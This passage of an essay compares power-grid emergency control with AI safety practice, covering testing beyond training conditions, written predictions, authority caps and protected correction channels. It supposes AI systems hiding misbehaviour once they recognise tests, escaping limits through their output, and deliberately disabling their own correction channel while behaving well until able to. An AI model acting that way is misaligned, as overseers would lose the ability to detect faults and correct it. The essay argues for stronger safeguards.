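Warnings from AI systems could also stop while the danger remained. A reply to Barak's post points out that future systems may get better at recognising tests, while developers have commercial reasons to train away any misbehaviour they observe. Observed misbehaviour could then fall to zero without anyone fixing the cause. When a solar farm disconnects, the event appears in the frequency record regardless of what its owner wants, so grid engineers do not have to wonder whether a year without incidents means that the equipment has learned to hide its faults.

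### What AI developers could borrow

Emergency control is useful to AI developers mainly as an example of how to collect evidence when test conditions differ from real ones. *AGI Ruin* lists three things developers would have to do to solve dangerous problems early: foresee them, make them appear in a safe setting, and find solutions that still work later. After Blue Cut, grid engineers reproduced the problem safely by replaying the fault into inverters, but they had not foreseen it because nobody had looked for it beforehand.

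Since no one can foresee every problem, it helps to measure how far beyond its training conditions a method still works. The learned policy for the synthetic Texas grid was tested on short circuits up to four times as long as any in its training, which is more informative than running thousands of extra tests on familiar ones. An AI developer could similarly report how a safety method's results change as models become more capable and tasks get longer, instead of giving one average score.

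Developers could also write down their predictions before each test, as Bonneville's engineers did before they connected their damping controller. If they could repeatedly predict how the next model would behave, their theory would deserve more trust. A wrong prediction would be a reason to stop before the next step. Neither result would show how a model behaves in conditions that no test can reach, but developers who can't predict its behavior in safe tests have little reason to be confident about how it would behave in dangerous conditions.

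Limits on authority are harder to apply to AI systems. A load-shedding policy connected to breakers for 300 megawatts of load cannot disconnect 400, whatever it computes. Developers can restrict an AI system's money, accounts and access to equipment in much the same way, which is well worth doing for systems that might make ordinary mistakes. But a system that writes text or code also acts through the people who use its work, and there is no measure like megawatts for that influence. Yudkowsky argues that a system much more intelligent than people might be able to escape its limits just by producing output that they read.

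Restricting a system also makes it less useful. The 300-megawatt cap, for example, limits how much the controller can help in the largest grid emergencies. *AGI Ruin* describes the same trade-off for AI and adds that a weak, safe system does not stop someone else from building a stronger one. A grid operator does not have this second problem, because nobody else can connect an uncapped controller to its breakers.

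Whatever limits developers set on a system, they must keep the means of correcting it out of its reach. *Irretrievability* describes how NASA lost Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further update could get through. In the 300-megawatt design, the load-shedding relays are separate devices that act on their own measurements, so a bad update to the policy cannot disable them.

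Viking's engineers accidentally disabled the channel they used to correct the spacecraft, and grid safeguards also deal mostly with accidents. An AI system with aims of its own might have a reason to disable its correction channel deliberately, and to behave well until it could. Testing a load-shedding network does not prepare engineers for this, because the network does not resist correction. After the worst blackout on record, people still controlled the power stations and could restart them, but they might not have that control after an AI system disabled its correction channel.
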